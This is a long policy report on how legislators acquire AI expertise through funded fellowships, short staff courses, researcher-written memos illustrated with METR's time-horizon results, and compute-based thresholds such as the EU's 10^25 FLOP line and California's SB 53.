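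Later critics have turned to chip exports. In August 2025, Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. The Washington Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, but got no answer, according to its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon told the paper that its fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". Horizon had placed fellows in both parties' congressional offices, nine with Republicans and six with Democrats.

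In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz raised a similar objection to outside-funded AI fellows in federal agencies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* quotes his "reasonable concerns" that they were shaping policy to benefit their funders. Cruz's own office has had a TechCongress fellow, so he presumably does not object to every outside adviser.

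TechCongress appears to have stricter funding rules than the other two programmes. According to its *About Us*, it takes no money from technology companies or other corporations, and no funder may provide more than 25% of its budget. Fellows also sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest. These rules came later, since the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman provided the first money. More recent funders include the Ford Foundation, which gave $615,000 in 2023, and the Packard Foundation, which gave $450,000 in both 2023 and 2026.

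All three programmes say that funders do not choose the fellows or their offices. But a donor who pays for AI fellows rather than fellows in general has already influenced what Congress gets advice about. TechCongress reduces this problem by recruiting generalists and letting each office decide what they work on. The 25% cap also helps, because no single donor can easily threaten to close the programme.

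Funding rules do less to address a fellow's own loyalties. Several of the 2026 fellows came from large technology companies, and some fellows return to industry afterwards. The fellow in Schatz's office who led teen safety work at Facebook may feel some sympathy for her former colleagues, but she may also be the person in the office best able to tell when Facebook's answers are incomplete. An office can benefit from such experience and limit the risk by having someone else check a fellow's advice on her former employer.

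### Borrowed advisers and permanent staff

Horizon's supporters and critics agree that outside fellowships have grown because Congress has too few technical staff of its own. House committees employed 2,233 people in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023, according to *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026). Most of the fall came in 1995, when the new Republican majority kept a promise to cut committee staff by a third.

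Lenhart was a TechCongress fellow in 2020 with the House antitrust subcommittee, which was investigating Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook. Over 16 months the subcommittee received nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people. The questions were so specific that they caught the companies' chief executives off guard. TechCongress fellows helped draft the final report, but Lenhart credits committee staff with leading the work. A fellow who arrives in spring and leaves in winter could not have run a 16-month investigation.

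Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, likewise told Bordelon that fellows typically leave within a year or two, which makes it almost impossible for Congress to build up expertise. Zwetsloot has said he hopes fellowships like his will one day be unnecessary.

In October 2026, apparently no House member's personal staff included anyone who worked only on AI (Irwin, 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*). Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to recruit the first, for a fellowship. Most technical knowledge reaches members through committee staff, most of whom are hired by the majority party. When Democrats take over the House in January 2027, some of the staff whom fellows have spent a year teaching may lose their jobs.

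## Can a short course teach policymakers enough about machine learning?

Most congressional staff who handle AI will never share an office with a technical fellow, and many cover several other subjects. Universities and research institutes instead offer them short courses lasting three days to twelve weeks. In that time a non-specialist can probably learn to ask an expert good questions, though not to check every answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether the best-known American courses achieve this. The best evidence comes from Pakistan, where economists randomly assigned officials to training in AI in one study and in statistics in another.

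### Three courses and an advice service

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) held its latest boot camp for congressional staff from 10 to 12 August 2026. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes biographies of 24 staffers from both parties. The timetable had 15 talks and panels, covering topics from data and chips to health care, energy and law, plus visits to a robotics centre and a national laboratory. On the second and third mornings, HAI staff reviewed the main ideas so far and took questions.

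The 2026 agenda has no exercise in which staffers test a model themselves. Earlier camps included a three-hour National Security Council simulation, which in 2023 dealt with an imagined crisis in the Taiwan Strait, according to Tech Brew's *Hill staffers get schooled on AI* (2023).

*Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship*, from Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy, describes a six-week course of case studies on how technology helps or hinders a law once it has passed. This would help a staffer whose bill depends on a new benefits website, but it is not a course in machine learning.

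GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy, asks the most of its students. They read for three hours a week and meet for two. To list the course on their CV, they must attend nine of the twelve sessions, write a policy memo or op-ed, and pass an interview exam. Mila's *AI Insights for Policymakers* is an advice service through which Canadian officials bring questions or a draft policy to a group of twelve experts.

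| Programme | Time | Participants | Practical work | Teachers | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Three days | Congressional staff | Laboratory visits and demonstrations | Mostly Stanford academics, some company speakers | Stanford sponsored the 2022 trips |
| Georgetown | Six weeks, 2.5 hours a session | Congressional staff | Case studies | A founder of the US Digital Service, with guest experts | Hewlett and Packard foundations |
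| GovAI | Twelve weeks, five hours a week | Federal staff and think-tank researchers | Memo or op-ed, interview exam | Discussion leaders and guests, including former AI company staff | Free to participants |
| Mila | Single meetings | Canadian policymakers | Experts test a draft policy | 12 Canadian academics | Free to participants |

Stanford and Georgetown both offer about 15 hours of classes. Georgetown spreads its sessions out, so students can try an idea at work before the next one. Stanford's students spend three days away from their daily work. Stanford's trips cost about $2,100 each in 2022, judging by the total in LegiStorm's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA*.

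### What an official needs to know

GovAI's syllabus covers how developers build general-purpose AI. Judging by their descriptions, none of Stanford's 2026 sessions focused on how a model learns or what a test score means, though speakers on data, chips and safety may have explained both. An official can understand the basics of both topics without writing code.

A language model is a huge set of numbers, plus a fairly ordinary program that does arithmetic with them. The numbers start out random. During training, software gives the model a passage of text, gets its probability for each possible next word, and looks up the word that came next. The software then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. A probability of 50% results in a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 1% results in 4.6. The software adjusts all the numbers slightly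 to lower the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of words.

Developers then train the model further on sample answers, ratings and tasks with checkable results, which teaches it to act as an assistant. An official who knows this can ask what the developer rewarded at that stage.

Training also explains why nobody can check a model by reading its code. If ordinary benefits software wrongly rejects widows, a programmer can look for the line responsible. A language model has no such line, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Researchers can interpret some of what happens inside a model, but not enough to certify how it will behave. They have to test it, and they learn only about the situations they try.

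A benchmark is a fixed set of such tests with a rule for scoring them. If a model gets 85% on 200 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so another model that scores 88% on a similar test may not be better. The score can also mislead if the questions were in the model's training data, or if the developer gave it ten attempts and counted the best. An official should ask about both, and whether the questions resemble the job the agency has in mind.

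AI costs are confusing because they are rising in one sense and falling in another. The computing power behind the most advanced models has recently doubled every six months, and at that pace it would rise sixteenfold during a two-year rulemaking. Meanwhile, better chips and methods make any given ability cheaper, so a small model may be able to do a task that only an expensive one could do a year earlier. A witness who says AI is getting cheaper and another who says the opposite may both be right, so it helps to ask which ability each one means, and at what date.

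### One question in five wordings

A simple classroom exercise shows why this matters for a law. Suppose a state wants a chatbot to tell residents whether they can get help with heating bills, and a draft rule requires it to be right at least 80% of the time. The class picks a household that clearly qualifies and writes the same question in five ways. They put each version to the model 20 times, starting a new conversation each time, because models usually choose their words partly at random. In a class of 25, that is four questions each. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

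| Wording | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Plain English | 20 |
| The agency's official terms | 19 |
| A text message full of spelling mistakes | 18 |
| Spanish | 17 |
| "I earn too much for this, don't I?" | 11 |

The model is right 85 times out of 100, so it passes. But it does badly when residents assume they earn too much, perhaps because it tends to agree with them. These residents most need a correct answer because they are already inclined not to apply. A company that could choose its own wording would submit the first version and report 100%.

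Requiring a model to score 80% on every wording would often fail a good model if each wording gets only 20 attempts. A model that is right 85% of the time on every wording has a 17% chance of getting 15 or fewer out of 20 on a given wording. Its chance of failing at least one of the five is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%. With 200 attempts per wording, that chance falls to roughly 10%.

The class has to decide who words the test questions, how many attempts to require, and whether the company must repeat the test after each update. The officials can do some of the teaching. A caseworker knows how residents really ask about heating bills, and a procurement officer knows whether the contract lets the agency demand a second test.

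### Do courses change what officials do?

Stanford's public evidence for its camp mostly concerns its popularity and its former students' careers. Stanford HAI (2023) reported a 40% rise in applications that year and noted that one early participant had joined President Biden's cabinet. The camp may attract people who would have had such careers anyway.

In *AI Education as State Capacity*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) randomly assigned elite Pakistani civil servants to AI workshops. The workshops made officials more willing to adopt AI and increased the funding they allocated to digitisation. The economists also randomly exposed officials to what they call "AI fairness activism", which reduced both. On an online platform, citizens rated AI-trained officials higher for effort, especially on land disputes, while the fairness activism lowered the ratings.

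The study shows that a course can change what officials want to do. It is much weaker evidence that they understood AI better, since an official can spend more on digitisation without being able to question the vendor.

The same economists, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), tested knowledge more directly in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, a study of statistics training. They worked with an academy that trains new members of Pakistan's elite civil service. The economists call the recruits deputy ministers, but these are officials who enter by examination, about 200 a year from 15,000 candidates.

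In October 2020 each official chose either a self-help book or *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to working out cause and effect from data. A lottery then decided which book they got. Officials had a 60% chance of getting their choice if they chose the statistics book and an 85% chance if they chose the self-help book. The analysis took each person's choice into account to avoid simply comparing people who like statistics with people who don't.

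Everyone wrote two essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising their book and one applying it to their job. In March 2021 each group met online for presentations by the best essayists, a half-hour video lecture by its book's author and a discussion. Both groups therefore did similar work and got similar attention.

| Outcome | Time after the books were assigned | Statistics group compared with self-help group |
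|---|---|---|
| Importance of quantitative analysis, on a five-point scale | 4 months, before the lecture | About 1 point higher |
| The same question | Same day, after the discussion | About 1.5 points higher |
| Would run a randomised trial before launching a policy | Same day, after the discussion | About 20 percentage points more likely |
| Research methods assessment | 6 months | 0.8 standard deviations higher |
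| Public policy assessment | 6 months | 0.5 standard deviations higher |
| Teamwork assessment | 6 months | No clear difference |

A gain of 0.8 standard deviations would lift an average official above nearly 80% of the comparison group. The academy ran the assessments as part of its normal programme, so officials had no reason to tailor their answers to please the researchers.

The team also asked the officials to choose between treating schoolchildren for worms and building school computer labs. The officials saw a prompt recommending the labs, then a short summary of a randomised study in which deworming raised later hourly earnings by 13%. Among trained officials who had expected a smaller effect, the share choosing deworming rose from roughly 40% to 80%. The self-help group hardly changed its mind. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Chen and Naseer, 2023) also reports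 that, about a year after the training, trained officials were twice as likely to recommend real funding for policies backed by trial evidence.

These are large effects for one book, two essays and an online session, and they make it plausible that a short AI course could work too. But the study covered 190 people in a single year's intake, and Mehmood and colleagues call for replication. They have run a second experiment, with tax officers. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022), the registration for both experiments, dates from December 2022, more than a year after the first paper, and lists no results for the second experiment.

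The Pakistani officials also had strong reasons to study. The workshop counted for 5% of their graduation requirements, their results could affect their postings, and the best essays won vouchers worth up to $150. Two-thirds of the change in attitudes had happened by the end of the reading and writing, before the lecture. The rest appeared in a survey straight after the discussion, when enthusiasm was probably at its highest. GovAI's course, with its reading, memo and exam, is the closest to this design, while Stanford's camp mostly resembles the lecture and discussion.

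The deworming result is also a little worrying, because trained officials moved towards a number in a short summary of one study. They had learned to respond to good evidence, but not necessarily to question it. An AI course with a similar effect might leave officials more impressed by benchmark scores but no more likely to ask who wrote the test questions.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

Much of what a course teaches about current models will be wrong within a year, a problem that courses in causal statistics don't have. Russell Wald, one of the Stanford organisers, who then ran HAI's policy work, said in 2023 that the field moves so fast that policy analysts easily "get lost in the details". His colleague Daniel Zhang hoped participants would leave with a conceptual framework.

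A short course works well for material that won't change, such as the margin of error on a 200-question test or the reason for trying several wordings. It works poorly for prices, compute thresholds and what models can do, which a staffer needs to check again before each bill. Advice like Mila's suits these topics better because an official can come back with a new question. A course could also end by giving each participant the name of a researcher who has agreed to take their calls.

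### Company speakers and company money

The Pakistani AI study gives some support to the worry that a slanted course could sway policymakers, so it matters who writes the syllabus. Workshops on AI pushed officials' spending in one direction, and activism about AI's fairness pushed it in the other.

Stanford's camp mixes academics with people who have a stake in AI regulation. In 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared on stage at dinner on the second night. The guests included a lawyer for the House committee on competition with China, which has an interest in where Nvidia sells its chips. That afternoon's panel on business consisted of a venture capitalist, the head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and an adviser from Google DeepMind. Critics of the industry, such as Deborah Raji, spoke in a separate session the day before.

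Avoiding company money would not remove these ties. Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, a summary of a press report, names a charitable foundation as the camp's main funder and says Wald's division takes no corporate funding. Yet Meta, Google and Anthropic supplied speakers. Some of the academics also have roles at companies. One 2026 speaker on chips advises the chipmaker TSMC, and John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, chairs the board of Google's parent company. The programme discloses both roles.

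Other offers expose staff to fewer independent views. Moore (2025), in *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break*, found that staffers took sponsored trips in August 2025 to conferences and company tours with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. In Pakistan, Alibaba Cloud is helping to run an AI leadership programme for officials, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Pakistan launches AI leadership programme for public sector with Alibaba Cloud* (2026). Alibaba sells the kind of computing services those officials might later buy.

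Rather than ban company speakers, organisers could seat them beside someone who disagrees, and let staff question both.

### What the teachers learn

HAI's leaders invited the 2026 participants to share their experience of making AI policy, and called this kind of exchange "fundamental to robust scholarship". But the organisers of these courses have published very little about what their lecturers learned. In 2023 Stanford quoted one participant, a lawyer for the House Judiciary Committee, who talked only about what the academics had taught.

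Experts probably learn the most from Mila's feasibility tests. A computer scientist who works through a draft policy can find out what the department is trying to do, which powers it has and which technical details it has left vague. Lecturers elsewhere could learn some of this by collecting the questions staff ask and looking for those no researcher has tried to answer.

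## What must AI researchers learn to write for policymakers?

A researcher who wants an official to act on a finding usually has to write it up a second time. The original paper covers what other researchers need to know about the method, but an official needs to know what to do, who can do it and by when. Policy practitioners learn on the job how to write for officials, and they can teach researchers to do the same. Ester Pink, for example, coached medical researchers in Edinburgh to brief a minister.

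Experiments suggest that short, timely emails can change how often legislators mention research. There is no good evidence yet that better-written briefs produce better laws.

### How a memo differs from a paper

| | Research paper | Policy memo |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Specialists who may want to repeat or attack the work | One official, or a few, with a decision to make |
| Reading time | Hours, for those who need the details | A few minutes, often between meetings |
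| Opening | A gap in earlier research | The recommendation |
| Evidence | Enough detail for others to check the result | The few findings that bear on the decision, and who produced them |
| Doubt | Error bars, robustness checks and a section on limitations | How sure the writer is, and what would change the advice |
| Ending | Questions for further research | Who does what next, and by when |

Research papers usually present the problem and method before the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, follows this order. Its abstract starts with the problem that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores is unclear. It then proposes a new measure, explains how METR timed people doing the tasks, and gives the first result in the fourth sentence. Researchers need this order because they can't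 judge the result without the method. An official who stopped after two sentences would learn that METR had a new measure but not what it found.

A memo's first sentence should also name the body with the power to act. The AI researchers who sought a copyright exemption in 2024 had a reasonable complaint but took it to an office that could not fix it. "Governments should test AI models more often" has a similar flaw because it doesn't make any particular official responsible for acting.

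After the recommendation, the official needs to see the alternatives and their downsides, including those of doing nothing. Researchers often leave out the staff time each option would take, which may be what the office has least of. They also tend to finish the analysis before asking when the decision is due. If a brief arrives the week after a committee has settled a bill's wording, the next chance to use it may be years away, so it helps to ask a staffer for the date before starting to write.

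Researchers need to take care with words that express confidence. Statisticians call an effect "significant" when chance alone would seldom produce it, but most other people take the word to mean "important". "Likely" is even vaguer. The UN's climate panel therefore defines it as a probability of at least 66%, and a memo writer can likewise put a number beside the word.

### One finding, written twice

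METR's time horizon measures how hard a task an AI model can do, expressed as the time a skilled person would need to do it. Many readers mistake it for how long a model can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish the same tasks several times faster than people do.

In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's latest results. A researcher might summarise them like this:

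> METR estimated the 50% time horizon of public frontier models, which is how long humans take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It used an expanded suite of mostly software tasks, adding longer tasks with checkable answers and tasks that are harder to score. Time horizons double about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours on the new checkable tasks. Models usually match or exceed skilled humans on coding and optimisation tasks. They are improving on harder-to-score tasks, but METR staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. The estimates depend on the tasks chosen and the human baselines, and may not generalise to other domains.

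Now suppose that the European Commission's AI Office tests five leading models once a year and has to decide by Friday whether to test them more often. (The schedule is invented, but the Commission does have the power to evaluate models.) The memo might open like this:

> The AI Office should test the five leading AI models every six months instead of once a year. METR, an independent tester, measures how long a skilled person would need for the hardest software tasks that a model can finish about half the time. That length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, so the results of an annual test would soon be out of date. However, METR mostly tested self-contained software work. Progress on other work may be slower, and models still do badly at some tasks that need judgement. Testing five models twice a year would take at least ten weeks, up from five. Testing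 only the two strongest twice a year would take four weeks, but could miss risks in the other three.

The biggest change is the recommendation, which METR did not make. The memo's writer decided that fresh results are worth five more weeks of staff time, a judgment that METR's data doesn't settle. A hurried reader may not notice that the first sentence is the writer's opinion while the next two report a measurement.

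The memo also drops the 27-hour figure, which a journalist would probably have led with, because it is much less certain than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and the 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. Without the figure, the official doesn't learn what models can do today, and would need to know that for a different decision, such as whether to restrict a model now.

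"Tenfold a year" comes from a doubling time of 3.6 months. A year contains 12 ÷ 3.6, or about 3.3, doublings, and 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. The yearly figure helps an official who thinks in annual budgets, but could suggest that models become ten times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The memo therefore uses "tenfold" only for task length.

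Researchers have to keep the phrase "about half the time" when they describe a model's time horizon. In a list of common misreadings, one of the measure's creators warned for METR (2026) that a time horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can hand over every shorter task. Some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Even "about half the time" leaves out how success varies between tasks, and an official will probably read it as even odds on every task. On tasks of roughly one and a half to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

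The phrase "some tasks that need judgement" covers two results. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The memo leaves out the more encouraging finding that models are also improving on hard-to-score work, which should go back in if there is room for another 20 words.

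Other evidence belongs on the second page. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam was criticising extrapolations from another index to METR's scale, which are easier to criticise than METR's direct measurements. An official who plans to use the test results to restrict a model should still know about both findings, but they matter less for deciding how often to test.

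The staff-time figures are based on METR's statement that one evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. They apply to an office that tests one model at a time and works at METR's speed, which a new team might not manage.

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, is another kind of document, a plain-language explainer that presents the main idea behind an earlier version of the chart and discusses what it means for AI policy in general. It would be good background for the official when they have more time.

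### Briefs, questions, comments and legal text

A one-page brief is for many readers, who may have different decisions to make or none yet. It should make one main point and draw on a body of research instead of one new paper. A researcher can leave a copy with a phone number on it after a meeting.

AI researchers must learn to write hearing questions that someone else can read out. In the US House of Representatives, members usually get five minutes each, including the witness's answers, so an executive can easily use up the time on a question like "Is your AI safe?" A technical researcher can supply a narrower question. For example, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason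 was that the information could help other developers. A member could ask whether Anthropic would show that evidence to the committee in private. Either answer would be useful, and the policy practitioner would know whether the committee had a way to receive secret material.

A consultation response should answer the agency's questions in the order they were asked and disclose who pays the writer. A US agency proposing a rule generally has to respond to significant comments, and a court can send the rule back if the agency ignores them. One specific objection, with evidence and replacement wording, is therefore worth more than several pages of general support.

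Draft legislative text is the hardest for most researchers, because its last reader may be a judge deciding whether a company broke the law. Suppose a bill covers "models that can work autonomously for long periods". A judge would have to guess how long is long, and METR's results would not help, because METR does not measure how long models work. A better attempt might be:

> A covered model is a model that completes at least half of the tasks in Annex A when the AI Office tests it. The Office may list a task only if at least three qualified engineers completed it, each in eight hours or more.

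A court could apply most of this once the bill defined "qualified engineer" and specified how many attempts a model gets. The policy practitioner would ask who updates the annex and how a company could know before the test whether the law covered it. The main advantage of Wiener's compute threshold in California was that companies could know this in advance. The researcher would point out that developers can train on the tasks if they are public. Either person working alone would probably miss some of these problems.

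### Do policymakers use what researchers send?

The largest experiment on this is the trial of the SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement (SCOPE), run by several of the people behind the congressional matching trial. Scott and colleagues randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators from health committees across the United States to receive emails about research and 1,016 to receive none. They kept the control group small because withholding information during the pandemic seemed unethical.

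Over about a year, the first group and their staff got up to 75 emails, or one or two a week. Each email went out under a researcher's name and had four short parts: an introduction, a reason the subject mattered now, a link to a fact sheet of one or two pages, and an offer to answer questions. The team picked subjects that legislative staff had been asking about, such as overdoses and child abuse.

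The team then counted the legislators' social media posts that mentioned COVID-19 and used any of about 200 research phrases, such as "data shows" or "evidence-based". Legislators who got the emails wrote 24% more of these posts (95% confidence interval: 4% to 48%). The absolute difference was small. About 70% of legislators wrote no such posts, and the averages over 16 months were 1.59 posts with the emails and 1.36 without, or roughly one extra post for every four legislators.

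The control group got nothing, so the trial also can't show whether a short brief works better than a long report, or a named sender better than an institution. Nobody checked whether the posts were accurate, and a post is much easier to write than a law. Scott and colleagues point out that the true effect could be larger, since legislators in the two groups shared buildings and sometimes staff.

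Legislators who got the emails wrote fewer posts about producing new research. Scott and colleagues suggest the legislators may have felt that enough research already existed. In AI policy, where the evidence is often thin, a confident fact sheet might make officials less inclined to fund the missing studies. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 31%, but the results section reports a ratio of 0.31, which means 69% fewer posts. A brief based only on the abstract would have repeated the mistake.

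For mentoring, the replies may matter more than the posts. Each mailing went to some 3,000 offices and led to about two substantial contacts on average, such as a request to meet or an invitation to testify. That is a low rate, but a researcher needs only one interested staffer to start a working relationship.

Smaller experiments have tested how to get an email noticed. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* (2022) summarises four randomised trials with state legislators and with state and federal staff. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by committee helped most often. How common the problem was in the recipient's state made little difference. The summary gives no effect sizes, and people who engage with an email may not use its contents.

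A researcher who only explains a bill may still influence whether legislators support it. Scott and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which legislators who received a nonpartisan technical briefing on a bill were 60% more likely to support it.

### The Texas training

*Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators* (Menendez, Roebuck and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the training in the Texas version of the matching programme. Of the 59 researchers, 13 came to a six-hour session in February 2020, and 46 watched about two hours of recordings from it. The live session included a mock meeting with a legislator about health education in schools.

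| Trainees' own ratings | Possible range | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of policymaking | 7–35 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
| Confidence in handling meetings | 10–40 | 32.3 | 33.7 |
| Need for more training | 9–45 | 33.3 | 28.4 |

The largest gain on any knowledge question was in understanding which common perceptions of researchers stop policymakers from trusting them. When asked what had helped most, 16 people named the policy process and 13 named communicating with legislators and their staff.

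These are self-ratings from people who had just taken a course, and the study had no control group. About 85% had already been in touch with a legislative office in the previous two years, so the results may not apply to an AI researcher who has never met a staffer. No one assessed the trainees' writing either. A stronger test would have AI researchers write a memo before the course and another after it. Officials could judge which version they would act on, without knowing which came first, and other researchers could check both for errors.

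### Should researchers recommend anything?

Many researchers are uneasy about writing this way. A writer who gets 120 words and wants a busy person to act has good reason to cut the caveats and choose the most alarming number. Readers may then exaggerate the claim further. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes people using METR's chart as proof that human-level AI or an apocalypse is close, and chief executives changing strategy because AI might replace whole departments. The chart measures none of these things. METR's researchers have published long lists of caveats, which presumably reach far fewer people than the chart.

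Practice at cutting and simplifying could make this worse. But a researcher who refuses to simplify leaves the job to someone who may know less, so it seems better to learn which caveats must stay, such as "about half the time".

The unease about advocacy goes deeper, because a memo is supposed to recommend something. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. set out the best-known version of this problem in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. He distinguishes an issue advocate, who tries to narrow the decision-maker's choices, ideally to one, from an honest broker, who tries to widen or at least clarify them so that the decision-maker can choose according to their own values. Pielke thinks both roles are legitimate in a democracy, but he objects to "stealth" advocacy, where experts present a political preference as though the science required it.

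By this standard, the memo to the AI Office is mostly advocacy. It mentions two alternatives, the annual test and the smaller six-monthly one, but it is written to support a choice already made. A broker's version would give each option equal space and add others, such as testing each model when it comes out. One person with one specialty would find this hard, and Pielke accepts that a group with varied views often does it better. The Office of Technology Assessment worked in much this way, using panels of people who disagreed.

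Menendez and colleagues borrow Pielke's term to describe their trainees as honest brokers who "support legislators' goals without lobbying". This is not quite what Pielke meant, because a researcher who helps a legislator pursue an existing goal may stay within the lobbying rules and still never mention a better alternative. The recorded course spent two minutes on the difference between advocacy and lobbying. Seven trainees listed the subject among the least helpful parts and five among the most helpful, and some wanted more detail.

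The conservation scientists Michael Nelson and John Vucetich argued in 2009 that researchers should be willing to advocate, because scientists are also citizens, and citizens ought to argue for what they have good reason to believe is right, as long as they do it honestly and openly. In practice, officials often ask an expert "What would you do?", and an expert who won't answer leaves the question to lobbyists. Choosing which options to list also takes judgement, so even a broker who only presents options isn't fully neutral.

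However, Scott and colleagues cite evidence that lawmakers trust university research more than work from advocacy groups and think tanks. Researchers who recommend something in every memo may lose some of that trust by coming to look like another interest group. That risk is probably greatest on questions that the technical evidence leaves mostly open, such as how much danger to accept from a new model.

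A conditional recommendation answers much of the objection. The memo could begin, "If the AI Office is unwilling to rely on results more than six months old, it should test the leading models twice a year." The official still gets a clear proposal in the first sentence and can see which part of the decision the researcher has left to them.

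## How do chip experts and policy analysts work together on governing computing power?

Lawmakers who want to regulate powerful AI models have mostly defined them by the computing power, or compute, used in training. Setting that threshold takes both experts who know how developers use chips and experts who know how a statute or an export licence works. Both kinds of expert have worked on training thresholds, export limits for chips, and ways to check where exported chips have gone.

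### Why compute attracted both professions

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, so governments struggle to control them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to control. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects, so a government can stop someone from getting them. Governments can count chips and the operations they perform. And a few companies dominate key steps in making the chips, so a rule for those companies affects everyone who buys from them.

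A government could use these properties to see who is training large models, to steer compute towards uses it favours, or to enforce a ban. Sastry and colleagues give examples such as a register of AI chips, compulsory reports on large training runs, and limits on how fast chips can exchange data. They disagree about which of these would be desirable.

A technical quantity becomes a legal one in several steps, and each step needs both kinds of knowledge.

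| Step | What chip experts know | What policy analysts know |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to measure | How a company could lower the figure without losing much performance | Whether an agency can demand the figure |
| Set the limit | Which models or chips fall on each side | How many companies the agency can supervise |
| Check compliance | What a chip can prove about itself, and how to fake it | Who may inspect, and what counts as a violation |
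| Update the rule | How fast hardware and methods are changing | Who can change the limit, and how long that takes |

### Working out a training threshold

Anyone can estimate a model's training compute from two numbers. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore:

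training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so training it took about 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 threshold in Wiener's California bill.

An official can check the answer against the company's chip-hours. Under the assumptions used earlier for that bill, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 13 million chip-hours and costs roughly $26 million. A company that paid for that many chip-hours but reported far fewer FLOP would need to explain the difference.

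Someone who doesn't know how the model works can get a badly wrong answer from the formula. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The correct count uses the 40 billion and comes to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold. An official who used all 600 billion would get 5.4 × 10^25 and conclude that the law applied.

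### Who chose the lines, and what they trigger

In December 2023, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states settled on a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But the developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. These legal provisions reduce the harm from relying on a rough technical measure by allowing its mistakes to be corrected.

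President Biden's October 2023 order used a total of 10^26 operations as a stopgap threshold until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria. The order also set a separate threshold for data-centre clusters, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives as 10^20 operations per second together with fast networking. A cluster running continuously at that rate would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations. The order contained both a total and a rate, which may explain why journalists confused them.

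California kept using the figure after President Trump revoked the order. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect the following January. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a safety framework. A state can probably check revenue more easily than training cost, which the vetoed bill used.

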